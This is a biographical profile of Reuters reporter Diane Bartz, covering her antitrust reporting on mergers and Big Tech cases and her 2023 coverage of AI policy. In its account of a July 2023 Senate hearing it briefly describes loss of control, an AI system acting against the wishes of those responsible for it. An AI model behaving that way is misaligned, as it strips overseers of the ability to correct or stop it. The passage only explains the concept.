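# Diane Bartz, antitrust and technology reporter at Reuters in Washington

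## From foreign news to the antitrust beat, 1991 to 2007

Diane Bartz covered antitrust for the news agency Reuters from 2007, and in 2023 she also reported on Washington's response to artificial intelligence. Antitrust, which most other countries call competition law, is the US law against monopolies, price fixing and mergers that reduce competition. She had covered the agencies that enforce it for about sixteen years before she began reporting on AI. One of those agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), opened an investigation of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in July 2023. Diane Bartz is not Andrea Bartz, the thriller writer who sued the AI company Anthropic over copyright.

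The outline of her career comes from a notice that Talking Biz News, a website about business journalism, ran when she was leaving Reuters. It is five short paragraphs long and doesn't quote her. Nearly everything else comes from her bylines on news stories, which are good evidence of what she covered and when, but not of what she thought about it.

### Agence France-Presse and the Reuters editing desk

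From 1991 to 1999, Bartz worked for Agence France-Presse, the Paris-based news agency. She wrote and edited English copy on US issues and translated stories about Latin America and Canada from Spanish and French into English.

She had also reported from the field. According to Talking Biz News, she covered the war in Bosnia, elections in Mexico, El Salvador and Nicaragua, a hostage-taking by rebels in Peru, hurricanes in Miami and New Orleans, and an AIDS summit in Canada. She also reported from Brazil, Chile, Croatia, Cuba, Grenada, Jamaica, Nigeria and Panama. The notice gives no dates or employers for these assignments. Some may have been for AFP and some freelance, since her freelance clients included the Washington Post, the London Independent and the Houston Chronicle. Most of the places are in Latin America or the Caribbean, which fits her languages. None of the assignments described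 in the notice is business news.

Bartz moved to Reuters in 1999 and spent her first eight years there as an editor, handling articles from Latin America, Canada and the United States for the agency's general news clients. There is little public record of her work from those years because agency stories name the editor only at the end, if at all, and websites that reprint them often drop that line.

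Congress publishes the names of the correspondents it admits to its press galleries, the workrooms and seats set aside for reporters in the Capitol. The Congressional Directory (2005) lists no Bartz, but the Congressional Directory's *Press Galleries* (2008) has the entry "Bartz, Diane: Reuters". Her absence from one list proves little by itself, but the two lists together fit the notice, which gives 2007 as the year she moved from editing to covering antitrust. The Congressional Directory (2020) still lists her, under Thomson Reuters, the name of the agency's parent company since 2008.

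The rules printed in the 2008 Congressional Directory limited the credential to full-time, paid correspondents who lived in the Washington area and needed on-site access to members of Congress and their staff. While they held it, correspondents could not do lobbying, paid advocacy, advertising or publicity work for any company, party, organization or government agency. Their employers also had to be editorially independent of any interest group that lobbied the federal government. These restrictions applied to everyone in the gallery, but they mattered for a reporter whose stories could move the share price of a company in a merger fight.

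### How a news agency works

AFP and Reuters are news agencies, whose reporters write stories for other organizations to publish. Reuters, which dates from 1851, supplies its journalism under contract to customers and partners, including newspapers, broadcasters and websites, as well as banks and trading firms that want the news quickly because they act on it. The "general news clients" for whom Bartz edited were presumably media customers.

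A publication that subscribes to a news agency can usually run the agency's stories whole, cut them, or give them its own headlines. It normally keeps the reporter's byline and credits the agency, so a search for an agency reporter's name turns up stories on the sites of publications where she never worked. On Fortune's *Leah Nylen* page, for instance, the bylines on stories about the FTC and the Justice Department list Nylen and her colleagues followed by "and Bloomberg", the news service that supplied the stories.

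The arrangement also affects how agency reporters write. They cannot know where a story will appear or who will read it, so they put the main fact in the first sentence and explain each institution they mention. When the FTC proposed in January 2023 to ban clauses that stop workers from joining a rival employer, the story under Bartz's byline in Insurance Journal described the commission as the agency "which enforces antitrust law". A reader of a local paper might need that explanation.

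Insurance Journal, a trade magazine for the insurance industry, reprinted some of her Reuters stories over several years, and many of the bylines that document her later work come from there. The reprints are dated and easy to check, but they are a poor guide to how she divided her time, because editors serving insurers and brokers chose them and had reason to prefer stories about hospitals, drug prices, data privacy and large lawsuits.

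Of ten Bartz stories that Insurance Journal ran between July and December 2023, four are about antitrust suits against Amazon and Google. Others deal with Meta's privacy dispute with the FTC, a suit by dozens of states over Instagram's effect on children, artificial intelligence, and cannabis snacks in packaging that looked like a well-known cookie's. None is mainly about a merger, although the FTC was fighting Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard in court at the time. This doesn't show that Bartz had stopped covering mergers, because Reuters was publishing far more than Insurance Journal chose to reprint.

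Bartz shared the byline on four of the ten stories with one or two colleagues, and the bylines don't show who reported which part. The dates on the stories can also be a few days late. Insurance Journal's story about Amazon asking a judge to dismiss the FTC's case is dated Monday, December 11, 2023, but according to its first sentence, Amazon made the request the previous Friday.

### The agencies on the antitrust beat

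A beat is the subject or set of institutions that a reporter covers regularly. An antitrust beat centers on two agencies with overlapping powers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but news organizations define beats differently. Victoria Graham, a Bloomberg Law reporter in Washington, also covered the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the financial markets, according to the Technology Policy Institute's podcast interview *Victoria Graham on Antitrust and Corporate Crime Journalism* (2018).

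The FTC is a commission with five seats. It enforces antitrust law through civil cases, which it can bring in federal court or before an in-house judge, whose decisions the commissioners can review. It also enforces consumer protection law, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division, run by an assistant attorney general, brings its civil cases in federal court. Unlike the FTC, it can also bring criminal charges, mainly against competitors who agree to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers, and executives can go to prison for those offenses.

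State attorneys general can also sue under antitrust law, whether or not the federal government does. One story in Insurance Journal's *Articles by Diane Bartz and Doina Chiacu* reports that 44 states accused the drug maker Teva of running a price-fixing scheme with 19 other companies.

The FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division both review proposed mergers. They agree on which of them will take each deal, mostly based on which knows the industry better. The FTC generally takes hospital mergers. In February 2022, it announced that it would sue to stop Rhode Island's two biggest hospital groups from combining, according to an Insurance Journal article under Bartz's byline. The Antitrust Division usually takes health insurance, and it reviewed the pharmacy chain CVS's purchase of the insurer Aetna. The agencies have also divided up the largest US technology companies, with the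 Justice Department suing Google and the FTC suing Amazon and Meta.

### How a merger review runs

A review normally starts with a filing. Companies whose deal exceeds a size threshold, which the FTC adjusts every year, must notify both agencies and then wait, usually 30 days, before completing it. Most deals raise no concern and go ahead after the wait. The agencies do not formally approve these mergers. They let the waiting period expire or end it early, and they can still sue later.

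If the agency handling the deal sees a possible problem, it can send the companies a "second request", a demand for internal documents, data and testimony. The companies then cannot close the deal until they have substantially complied, which can take months, and waited again, usually for another 30 days. They often agree to give the government more time. A second request is news to investors because it means the deal will be slow and may fail. Reporters cannot always get this news easily. The law keeps merger filings confidential, so they depend on what companies disclose to shareholders, on court papers, and on people who know about the review and will talk.

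The review can then end in three ways. The agency may drop its investigation, which clears the deal. It may accept conditions, typically a promise to sell the part of the business where the two companies compete. Or it may go to court to block the merger.

At the FTC, the commissioners vote on a settlement that sets conditions on a merger and take public comments. The Antitrust Division has to file its settlement in federal court, where a judge decides whether it is in the public interest. This is why a story in the Insurance Journal selection is headlined "U.S. Asks Court to Approve CVS-Aetna Merger". The Justice Department had already settled with the companies, and the settlement, rather than the merger itself, needed the judge's approval.

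When the government sues to block a merger, it has to persuade a judge that the deal may substantially lessen competition, which usually means arguing first over what the market is and who competes in it. The FTC commonly asks a federal court to pause the deal while its in-house case goes forward. The court's ruling on that request often decides the outcome, because companies seldom want to keep a merger pending through another year or more of litigation, and some abandon the deal as soon as the government sues.

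### Antitrust and consumer protection

The FTC enforces both antitrust and consumer protection law, so a reporter who covers the commission has to write about both, and the two are easy to confuse. In an antitrust case, the government has to show that a company gained or kept its power by shutting out rivals, that competitors made an illegal agreement, or that a merger would weaken competition. In a consumer protection case, it only has to show that a company deceived its customers or treated them unfairly, regardless of the company's size or its effect on competition.

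In July 2023 the FTC took action against six companies selling cannabis snacks, including "Stoneos", which it thought looked too much like Oreos, Bartz reported in Insurance Journal. The case was not about market dominance. A month earlier Publishers Clearing House, which runs sweepstakes, had agreed to pay $18.5 million in a case about misleading consumers, according to another of her stories in Insurance Journal.

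The confusion arises partly because lawyers also argue about harm to consumers in antitrust cases. When Amazon asked a court in December 2023 to dismiss the FTC's antitrust suit, it argued that the government had shown no such harm. In antitrust cases, the phrase means the higher prices, worse service and reduced choice that result from weaker competition. A company can weaken competition without lying to its customers, and vice versa.

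The remedies also differ. An antitrust court can order a company to change its conduct or, at the extreme, break it up. Consumer protection cases more often end with an order to stop a practice and, where the law permits, compensation for the people harmed. In July 2020 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the FTC could keep forcing scam artists to give up their gains, as Insurance Journal reported under Bartz's byline. In 2021 the justices ruled that the provision the FTC had relied on did not allow it.

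According to Bartz's story in Insurance Journal, the FTC was investigating OpenAI for possible violations of consumer protection law, so it did not need to decide whether the company had a monopoly before starting.

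## Antitrust reporting from mergers to Big Tech, 2007 to 2023

Bartz moved to the antitrust beat in 2007, but few of her stories from the first ten years are easy to find with her byline intact. Copies survive on a blog and a local news site in Illinois, and other publications described some of her reporting. These sources show that she covered large mergers and the FTC's first antitrust investigation of Google, but there are too few to show how she divided her time.

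### Concert tickets, Google and the dollar stores

In June 2009 Ticketmaster, the dominant US ticket seller, was trying to combine with the concert promoter Live Nation. In *U.S. seen opposing LiveNation, Ticketmaster deal*, Bartz (2009) predicted that the Justice Department would most likely oppose the deal, leaving the outcome to depend on the courts and on how willing the companies were to fight. Reuters labeled the piece an analysis, a format that allows reporters to make forecasts. She supported hers by citing four antitrust lawyers, two of them former FTC officials. Two of the four expected the government to sue. One of those two thought Ticketmaster would win in court, and the other thought the odds were impossible to predict.

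Part of the difficulty was classifying the merger. A horizontal merger joins competitors, while a vertical merger joins companies at different stages of the same supply chain. Live Nation mainly promoted concerts and Ticketmaster sold the tickets, so the deal looked vertical. But Live Nation had launched its own ticketing service that January, and Ticketmaster had bought a company that managed more than 200 artists. One of the lawyers, Andre Barlow, guessed that the department had found evidence that Live Nation wanted to compete with Ticketmaster. Department documents later supported him. They put Live Nation's share of ticketing at 16.5% soon after it entered the business, nearly all of it taken from Ticketmaster, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ticketmaster-Live Nation merger gets Justice Department's approval*.

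The forecast was about half right. The department sued in January 2010, but it settled the same day and let the merger go ahead on conditions, including a ban on retaliating against venues that chose another ticket seller. The government sued again in 2024. In January 2026, it told the judge that venues that dropped Ticketmaster lost about five Live Nation concerts a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Live Nation Freezes Out Venues That Ditch Ticketmaster, US Says* (2026). At the time, it wanted the company broken up. By June, it had proposed a settlement that would leave Live Nation in control of Ticketmaster, and some of the department's antitrust lawyers objected, according to McNamara's *DOJ Lawyers Push Back on Live Nation-Ticketmaster Antitrust Settlement* (2026).

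Bartz's October 2012 report on Google drew more attention. She wrote that four of the FTC's five commissioners had become convinced that Google illegally used its dominance of search to hurt rivals, and that the fifth was skeptical. Columbia Journalism Review called the report a Reuters scoop. The full text in Dawn (2012), a Pakistani newspaper, has no byline, but Datamation's *FTC Said to Be Close to Filing Antitrust Suit Against Google* quotes the same passage and names Bartz as the author.

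The story relied on three unnamed sources who wanted to protect working relationships. Rival travel, shopping and entertainment sites had complained that Google ranked them low to steer users toward its own services, and one source said the low rankings often pushed companies into buying more Google ads. The FTC commissioners were also weighing a complaint that Google withheld data advertisers needed to compare its ads with those on Bing or Yahoo. A related inquiry concerned Google's handling of essential smartphone patents. At about the same time, according to Datamation, Bloomberg reported that FTC investigators had circulated a memo of more than 100 pages recommending a lawsuit.

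The FTC did not sue Google. In January 2013 it closed its inquiry into search rankings, and Google made commitments on the advertising data and the patents. Reuters (2015), citing the Wall Street Journal, later reported that key FTC staff had favored suing. This supports Bloomberg's account of the memo but doesn't show whether Bartz counted the commissioners correctly. The commissioners may have changed their minds after October, and her story said the case could end in a settlement.

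In January 2015 Bartz was covering the takeover contest for Family Dollar, a discount chain that had agreed to sell itself to Dollar Tree for $8.5 billion. It had rejected a hostile $9.1 billion offer from Dollar General because that deal might not clear antitrust review. Many shareholders were still tempted by the higher offer, and in December they had postponed their vote on the Dollar Tree deal. Dollar Tree eventually bought the company after agreeing with the FTC to sell 330 stores.

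AT&T bid $85 billion for Time Warner, the owner of CNN and Warner Bros, two weeks before the 2016 presidential election. In *AT&T-Time Warner deal sparks calls for scrutiny in Washington*, Edwards and Bartz (2016) reported skepticism in both parties. Donald Trump had said he would block the takeover, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the administration to "kill" it. The reporters pointed out that the Justice Department, not the president, had the power to reject the deal. AT&T's general counsel had said that the government always approved vertical mergers like this one, but the department, which needed a judge's agreement to block the deal, sued in November 2017 and lost.

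### Health insurers and foreign buyers

More reporting is on record from 2017, often about health insurance. Insurance Journal lists these stories, without dates or separate bylines, on a page headed with the names of Bartz and Doina Chiacu, another Reuters reporter. One story is about a fatal engine explosion on a Southwest Airlines flight, so the page is weaker evidence of Bartz's own work than a bylined story would be, though its merger coverage fits her beat.

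Anthem wanted to buy Cigna, a smaller health insurer, for $54 billion. The Justice Department sued to block the horizontal merger in July 2016, and a federal judge ruled against the deal the following February. An appeals court upheld her decision in April 2017 because the merger would have led to higher healthcare prices.

CVS's $69 billion purchase of Aetna was larger but mostly vertical, joining a pharmacy chain and drug-benefit manager with an insurer. The American Medical Association urged the Justice Department to stop the deal and warned that prescription prices could rise. The department cleared it in October 2018 after Aetna agreed to sell its Medicare drug plans, the main business in which the two companies competed. Judge Richard Leon, who had to review the settlement, scolded the government and took months over a step that is usually routine. He approved the settlement in September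 2019, after CVS and Aetna had already completed the merger. Insurance Journal ran a story on the approval under Bartz's byline alone.

Foreign takeovers can also need a separate national security review, which they can fail even if they pass the antitrust review. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies led by the Treasury, examines whether a foreign buyer could gain access to sensitive technology or data.

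China's Oceanwide agreed to buy Genworth Financial, a US insurer, but the deal stalled over Chinese access to Americans' personal data. One story on the Bartz and Chiacu page reported that Genworth was still pursuing the sale. The committee cleared the deal in June 2018, but the purchase was still incomplete when Genworth ended the agreement in 2021. Another story on the page covered bills to tighten the committee's reviews. A lobbying group for foreign companies with US operations, such as Siemens and the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev, had dropped its opposition to the bills. Congress passed a version in August 2018 that extended the committee's powers to some smaller investments in companies holding sensitive personal data.

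### The turn to Big Tech

From 2019, much more of Bartz's bylined work was about technology companies. In October 2020 she and Nandita Bose reported the findings of a House antitrust panel that had investigated Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. The panel accused the four companies of abusing their market power and called for reforms, including separating some of their businesses. Congress did not pass the main bills that came out of the investigation, so most of the pressure on the companies came from lawsuits.

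The Justice Department filed the first of the big federal cases that month, accusing Google of illegally maintaining its dominance in search. According to Insurance Journal, Bartz and Paresh Dave reported in November that a bipartisan group of states was preparing its own suit against the company. The FTC sued Facebook in December. A year later Bartz wrote a roundup, "How Big Tech Is Faring in U.S. Lawsuits and Probes".

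She also covered complaints against the companies that would have been hard to address through antitrust law. When the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen told Congress in October 2021 that the company put profits ahead of safety, Bartz co-wrote a story with David Shepardson and, the next day, another with Elizabeth Culliford about whether the United States needed a social media regulator. Breaking up Facebook through an antitrust suit might have left smaller social networks with the same effects on their users.

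Bartz continued to cover mergers. In June 2021 she reported which judge would hear the government's challenge to a merger of the insurance brokers Aon and Willis, a small development that matters to investors trying to predict the outcome. The companies abandoned the merger the next month. In November 2022 she previewed a Senate hearing on Kroger's proposed $25 billion purchase of the rival supermarket chain Albertsons. A federal judge blocked the purchase two years later.

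Bartz (2022), in *U.S. keeps losing antitrust court battles but few expect pullback*, counted four recent government defeats at antitrust trials. The legal experts she consulted did not expect the Biden administration to slow down, and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, had told lawmakers that taking risks in court was part of the job. Less than four months later, his division filed its second major case against Google.

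### Following the Google advertising case

The new case concerned the software used to buy and sell ads on websites. When someone opens a web page, the publisher's ad server offers the empty space, an exchange auctions it in a fraction of a second, and advertisers bid through separate buying tools. Google owned leading products at each stage. The government argued that Google used them to shut out competitors and keep too much of the money, and it wanted Google to sell its ad manager suite, which combined the ad server and the exchange.

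The Justice Department and eight states, including California, sued Google on January 24, 2023, alleging that it had monopolized ad tech, and Bartz and Shepardson covered the complaint. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit Against Google for Monopolization of Ad Tech* (2023) confirms that the plaintiffs filed in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. Insurance Journal ran four more stories on the case by the end of April, all by Bartz alone.

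Google first tried to move the Justice Department's advertising case to New York, where a judge was already hearing similar claims from many plaintiffs, including Texas. Bartz (2023), in *US judge rules against Google, keeps DOJ advertising case in Virginia*, reported from Alexandria that Judge Leonie Brinkema had refused. Google's lawyer had warned that two courts might reach conflicting judgments. The government's lawyer replied that joining the larger case would be inefficient and that there were real differences between the claims. Bartz explained that the location mattered because the Virginia court had a reputation as a "rocket docket" for deciding cases quickly, while the New York case was likely to move more slowly.

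On March 27 Google asked Brinkema to dismiss the lawsuit. Bartz reported in Insurance Journal that nine more states, including Michigan and Nebraska, joined the suit in April, bringing the total to 17. Their support made it harder to portray the case as one administration's project, though it did not strengthen the legal claims.

Brinkema denied Google's motion on April 28. Google had argued that the government drew the market too narrowly by leaving out powerful competitors such as Facebook, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Denies Google's Motion to Dismiss Advertising Antitrust Case* (2023). Google also said that the government put the company's ad exchange at only "more than 50%" of the market, short of the 70% needed to allege market power. The arguments support each other because a wider market would make Google's share smaller. At this stage, a judge assumes that the facts in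 the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. The ruling therefore let the government try to prove its case without deciding whether the case was right.

In both her March and April stories, Bartz opens with the ruling and quotes one short sentence from the judge. She then explains how the case began, for readers who missed the earlier stories, using the same phrase each time, "The government, which filed the ad tech lawsuit in January". Both stories include Google's denial of wrongdoing. Bartz also had to keep this case separate from the search case, which was before another judge in Washington. Her April 13 story, about Google's argument that a "superior product" is not unlawful, belongs to the search case, although it ran between two of her stories on advertising.

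The choice of court did speed things up. The advertising case went to trial in September 2024, less than 20 months after the complaint, while the search case had taken almost three years. In April 2025 Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publishers' ad servers and ad exchanges. She sided with Google on the tools that advertisers use, finding that advertisers had a choice of options. Her evidence included a business owner who had switched from Google's AdWords to Instagram, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*. Instagram belongs to Facebook's parent company, so Google's complaint about missing competitors, which had failed in April 2023, had some merit in one of the three markets.

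On September 2, 2026, Brinkema ruled that Google would not have to sell its ads business but would have to change its conduct, without yet specifying how, according to Axios' *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business* (2026). In the search case, a judge found in 2024 that Google had broken antitrust law, but the company also did not have to give up its Chrome browser or Android operating system, Axios noted.

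### The cases against Meta and Amazon

The FTC's main case against Meta concerned its acquisitions of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, which the agency said Facebook had made to get rid of competitors. The FTC had reviewed both deals at the time and allowed them. In July 2022 Bartz reported that the company wanted a court to make the agency hand over eight documents from its old merger files. Meta could use the documents in its defense if they showed that FTC staff had seen little harm in the purchases. In September she covered an attempt by a group of states, led by New York, to revive a parallel lawsuit that a judge had thrown out. An appeals court rejected the attempt the following April.

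In a second case, over a much smaller deal, the FTC sued in July 2022 to stop Meta from buying Within, the maker of a virtual reality fitness app. When the hearing opened that December, the government accused Meta of trying to buy its way to dominance in the metaverse, Katie Paul and Bartz reported in Insurance Journal. The FTC had to persuade a judge that the purchase would harm competition in a young market, which was hard to prove because that competition had barely begun. The judge refused to halt the deal, and Meta completed it in February 2023.

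The case over Instagram and WhatsApp lasted much longer, but the FTC lost it too. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the agency had not proved that Meta held a monopoly, and the FTC appealed in January 2026.

The FTC sued Amazon in September 2023, and Bartz covered the lawsuit, which Insurance Journal called "long-awaited." Five weeks later, a fuller version of the complaint became public, and Bartz, Arriana McLymore and Shepardson reported the agency's allegation that Amazon had made more than $1 billion with a secret pricing algorithm. Many such details were blacked out in the original complaint. Insurance Journal's last story on the case under her byline that year covered Amazon's request for dismissal in December. The judge let most of the case continue in 2024 and scheduled the trial for February 2027.

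### Privacy and consumer protection

Bartz reported on privacy throughout these years, often with colleagues. In November 2019 alone, she and Dave covered California's investigation of Facebook's privacy practices, she and Bose reported Microsoft's promise to honor California's privacy law nationwide, and she wrote on her own about a privacy bill from Senate Democrats. California's law mattered nationally because Congress had not passed a general privacy law.

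The FTC handled privacy mainly as a consumer protection matter, and many of her stories were about settlements. In May 2022 she and Paul reported that Twitter would pay $150 million over allegations that it had misused private information, such as phone numbers, to target ads. Users had given the numbers to secure their accounts. States brought similar cases, and that November Bartz and Alexandra Alper reported that Google had agreed to pay 40 of them $391.5 million over location tracking.

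In February 2023, GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for failing to tell customers that it had shared their health information with companies such as Facebook and Google. The case was important because it was the first time the FTC had enforced its rule on notifying people about health data breaches. That June, the FTC reached a larger settlement with Publishers Clearing House. Its main complaint was that the company led people to believe they had to buy something to enter its sweepstakes or improve their chances of winning.

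The largest penalty in these stories was Facebook's. In July 2019 Shepardson and Bartz reported that the FTC had approved a settlement of roughly $5 billion over the company's sharing of user data with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. According to an earlier story on the Bartz and Chiacu page, investors were not very worried about the coming fine because Facebook was still adding users and had beaten profit forecasts. The settlement also put the company under a long-term privacy order, which the FTC proposed to tighten in May 2023, partly by banning Meta from making money from data about users under 18. Bartz also reported that Meta went to court that November to stop the agency from reopening the case.

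## AI policy reporting in 2023 and departure from Reuters

On February 13, 2023, Insurance Journal ran a story by Bartz about Congress's growing interest in ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier. At least eight more AI stories with her byline or credit followed that year. She mostly covered AI at Congress, the FTC and the court where Google was on trial, all institutions she already knew.

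### ChatGPT reaches Congress

Carrier Management (2023), another insurance trade magazine, also carried the February story. It credits Bartz as the reporter, with additional reporting by Suzanne Smalley and Jeffrey Dastin. Much of the material came from congressional aides. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited Capitol Hill in January and met several Democrats interested in technology, including Senators Mark Warner, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal. An aide to Wyden said the senator had pressed Altman about biases that could lead to discrimination in housing or jobs. Another aide was hearing mainly from educators, who were worried about cheating.

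Schools in New York and Seattle had already banned ChatGPT because of plagiarism. The story's national security concerns were more speculative. Andrew Burt, managing partner of a law firm focused on AI liability, expected hostile governments and other groups to use such systems to produce false or harmful information in bulk. He had talked to lawmakers who were considering whether to regulate ChatGPT, but said he could not name them.

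Representative Ted Lieu had introduced a resolution, written by ChatGPT, that urged Congress to focus on AI. The reporters also included ChatGPT's response to a question about how it should be regulated. The response was a disclaimer about having no position on specific laws, followed by a list of possible subjects for regulators, such as data privacy, bias and transparency, most of which human critics had already raised.

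### The choices facing Congress in May

Three months later, Congress was considering how to regulate AI as well as whether to. Bartz and Dastin (2023) interviewed a senator, congressional staff, AI companies and interest groups, and laid out the main proposals in *AI in Washington's crosshairs but consensus far from certain*.

IBM and the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, wanted what they called a risk-based approach, which would regulate only critical uses of AI. For example, the Food and Drug Administration would scrutinize a system that diagnosed cancer, but AI for entertainment would not be regulated. Senator Michael Bennet, a Democrat, thought this was not enough and preferred a "values-based approach" that put privacy, civil liberties and rights first. He had introduced a bill to create a government task force on AI.

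Jordan Crenshaw of the Chamber said a video recommendation might not pose as high a risk as a decision about someone's health or finances. An aide to Bennet replied, in effect, that risk-based rules could miss AI that recommended videos promoting white supremacy. How risky recommendations seem depends partly on whether regulators look at a single one, which does little damage, or at the whole system, which makes a great many.

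A third proposal came from Cullen O'Keefe, a research scientist at OpenAI. In a talk at Stanford University that April, he had suggested a new agency that would require companies to get a license before training powerful AI models or running the data centers behind them. Under this plan, the government could step in before anyone had decided what to use a model for. The risk-based approach is harder to apply to a model like the one behind ChatGPT, which its developer might sell to both a hospital and a games studio. This was why lawmakers were also debating whether to regulate the developer of an AI system or the company that used it to deal with customers.

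Under Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's plan, independent experts would test new AI technologies before release. Others wanted Congress to do less. Adam Kovacevich, head of the pro-technology group Chamber of Progress, said the big companies' priority was to prevent a "premature overreaction". A Senate Republican aide warned against government micromanagement of computer code. Bartz and Dastin gave reasons to expect slow progress, including a polarized Congress and a presidential election the next year, but didn't predict which approach would prevail.

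In 2023, Insurance Journal published a shortened version of the story under a new headline, *Washington Is Determined to Govern AI, but How?* This version omits both the paragraph about whom the reporters had interviewed and the reason for the story's timing, which was that Altman would testify to a Senate panel the next day.

At that hearing, his first before Congress, Altman said he was nervous about the use of AI to interfere with elections. Bartz, Siddiqui and Dastin (2023) reported in *OpenAI chief concerned about AI being used to compromise elections* that Senator Mazie Hirono asked him about a viral fake picture of Donald Trump being arrested. Altman answered that creators should make clear that such images are generated.

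He also suggested that the United States consider licensing and testing requirements for AI development. When senators asked which models should need a license, he gave the example of one that could persuade people or manipulate their beliefs. That line would be hard to draw, since advertisements and political speeches also persuade people. IBM's Christina Montgomery stuck to her company's position and urged Congress to focus on the areas where AI could do the most harm to society.

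In a Washington speech nine days later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also called for licensing, but only for the most critical forms of AI. His biggest concern was deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, audio or video. Bartz (2023) reported in *Microsoft chief calls for humans to rule AI, safeguard critical infrastructure* that Smith was particularly worried about influence operations by Russia, China and Iran. Smith wanted the developers of powerful models to keep track of how customers used them, much as banks must check who their customers are. He also wanted export controls to keep models from being stolen, and "safety brakes" on AI that ran the electric grid, the water supply or other critical infrastructure.

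Insurance Journal put deepfakes in its headline, while the version on the financial site Investing.com emphasized human control. Smith had discussed both in the speech but ranked deepfakes first.

OpenAI and its main backer, Microsoft, were both asking for licenses that their future competitors would also need. Licensing can protect the public, but it can also shield established companies from smaller ones that cannot afford to comply. None of the three May stories quotes anyone on that possibility, although it was close to Bartz's usual subject, antitrust.

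### The FTC investigates OpenAI

While Congress debated new laws, the FTC was investigating OpenAI under an existing one. The Washington Post first reported the investigation in July 2023, and Reuters followed with its own story. Insurance Journal credits the Reuters story to Bartz alone, while Carrier Management (2023) credits Bartz in Washington and four colleagues in Bengaluru, India.

The FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records about how it handled the risks of its AI models. Among other things, the agency asked what the company had done about the potential for its products to generate false, misleading or disparaging statements about real people. *The FTC’s Investigation of OpenAI* (2023), a report by the law firm Mintz for its clients, explains that the document is formally called a civil investigative demand. It works much like a subpoena. The company has to answer questions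 and hand over documents, and the FTC can ask a court to enforce the demand, but the agency has not yet accused the company of breaking the law.

The FTC could investigate OpenAI without an AI statute because the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices applies regardless of the technology a company uses. According to Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023), the demand covered unfair or deceptive privacy and data security practices, as well as possible harm to consumers, including to their reputations.

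Deception and unfairness have separate legal tests. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If OpenAI had promised to keep users' data safe and failed to do so, for example, the FTC could have brought a deception case. A false answer from ChatGPT would not be enough by itself, because the test concerns what the company led customers to believe about the product.

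A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. This test might cover a case in which ChatGPT falsely linked someone to a crime, because that person might never have used ChatGPT and would have had no way to avoid the harm. The FTC would still have had to prove that the injury was substantial, and OpenAI could have pointed to ChatGPT's benefits to its many users.

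Altman said OpenAI would work with the FTC. He also said the company had built GPT-4, its latest model, on years of safety research and had designed its systems to learn about the world, not private individuals.

The Reuters story called the investigation the strongest regulatory threat to OpenAI so far. That is debatable, because Italy's privacy regulator had already forced ChatGPT offline in March, and OpenAI restored it only after agreeing to changes such as age verification. The FTC had only asked questions, and it had brought no case against OpenAI as a result of the investigation by the time Bartz left Reuters. The law it was using also could not do what O'Keefe and Schumer wanted, because it allowed the agency to pursue a company for unfair or deceptive conduct but not to require a license or a safety test before every release.

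### Voluntary promises and a Senate hearing

The White House sought some of those safeguards through voluntary commitments. On July 21, seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic, promised to test their systems thoroughly before release, share information about reducing risks and invest in cybersecurity. They also agreed to develop a way to watermark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that people could recognize it. *OpenAI, Google, others pledge to watermark AI content for safety*, by Bartz and Hu, described the commitments as a perceived win for the Biden administration's effort to regulate AI, but noted that it was unclear how the watermark would show up when people shared the material.

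Four days later, Blumenthal chaired a Senate hearing on more extreme dangers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified that AI could help people without the necessary skills develop biological weapons. His company had studied the problem with biosecurity experts and found that existing AI tools could fill in some of the steps that normally require considerable expertise. He said AI could not yet help anyone build a complete weapon, but called this a "medium-term" risk.

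Bartz reported in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* that senators from both parties were alarmed that AI might be used for a biological attack. The quotations in her story support the claim of bipartisan alarm better than the claim that it focused on biology. Josh Hawley, the only Republican she quoted, asked in general terms for safeguards to make sure the technology was good for Americans. Blumenthal said that the experts building AI systems were "warning of human extinction" and that he wanted to use the hearing to write laws.

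Bartz did not follow up on the remark about extinction in her story. Anthropic's concern about biological weapons was misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm. Loss of control is a different problem, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) page lists two other witnesses, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Bartz quoted neither of them, though both had publicly warned about loss of control.

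*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users are concerned about such risks, described the hearing differently. Its author had expected to find only a handful of quotations about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and was surprised by how much of the hearing dealt with it and related topics. Someone looking for those passages would notice them more. Bartz was writing a short news story about a hearing that began at 3 p.m., and she may have filed it before the hearing ended.

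Bartz wrote little more about losing control in her other AI stories of 2023. Her May story about Altman's testimony mentions, in half a sentence, critics who warned that AI could end humanity. She reported that Smith wanted safety brakes to keep people in control of critical infrastructure, but not how he thought control might be lost. The dangers she covered in more detail were mostly ones that Washington already had agencies or committees to deal with: fraud, discrimination, election interference and attacks by foreign governments.

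### AI in the Google trial

On October 2, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in the government's antitrust trial over Google's search business. He discussed why Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had failed to catch up with Google, and complained about a new competition among companies for the text and other content they needed to train AI models.

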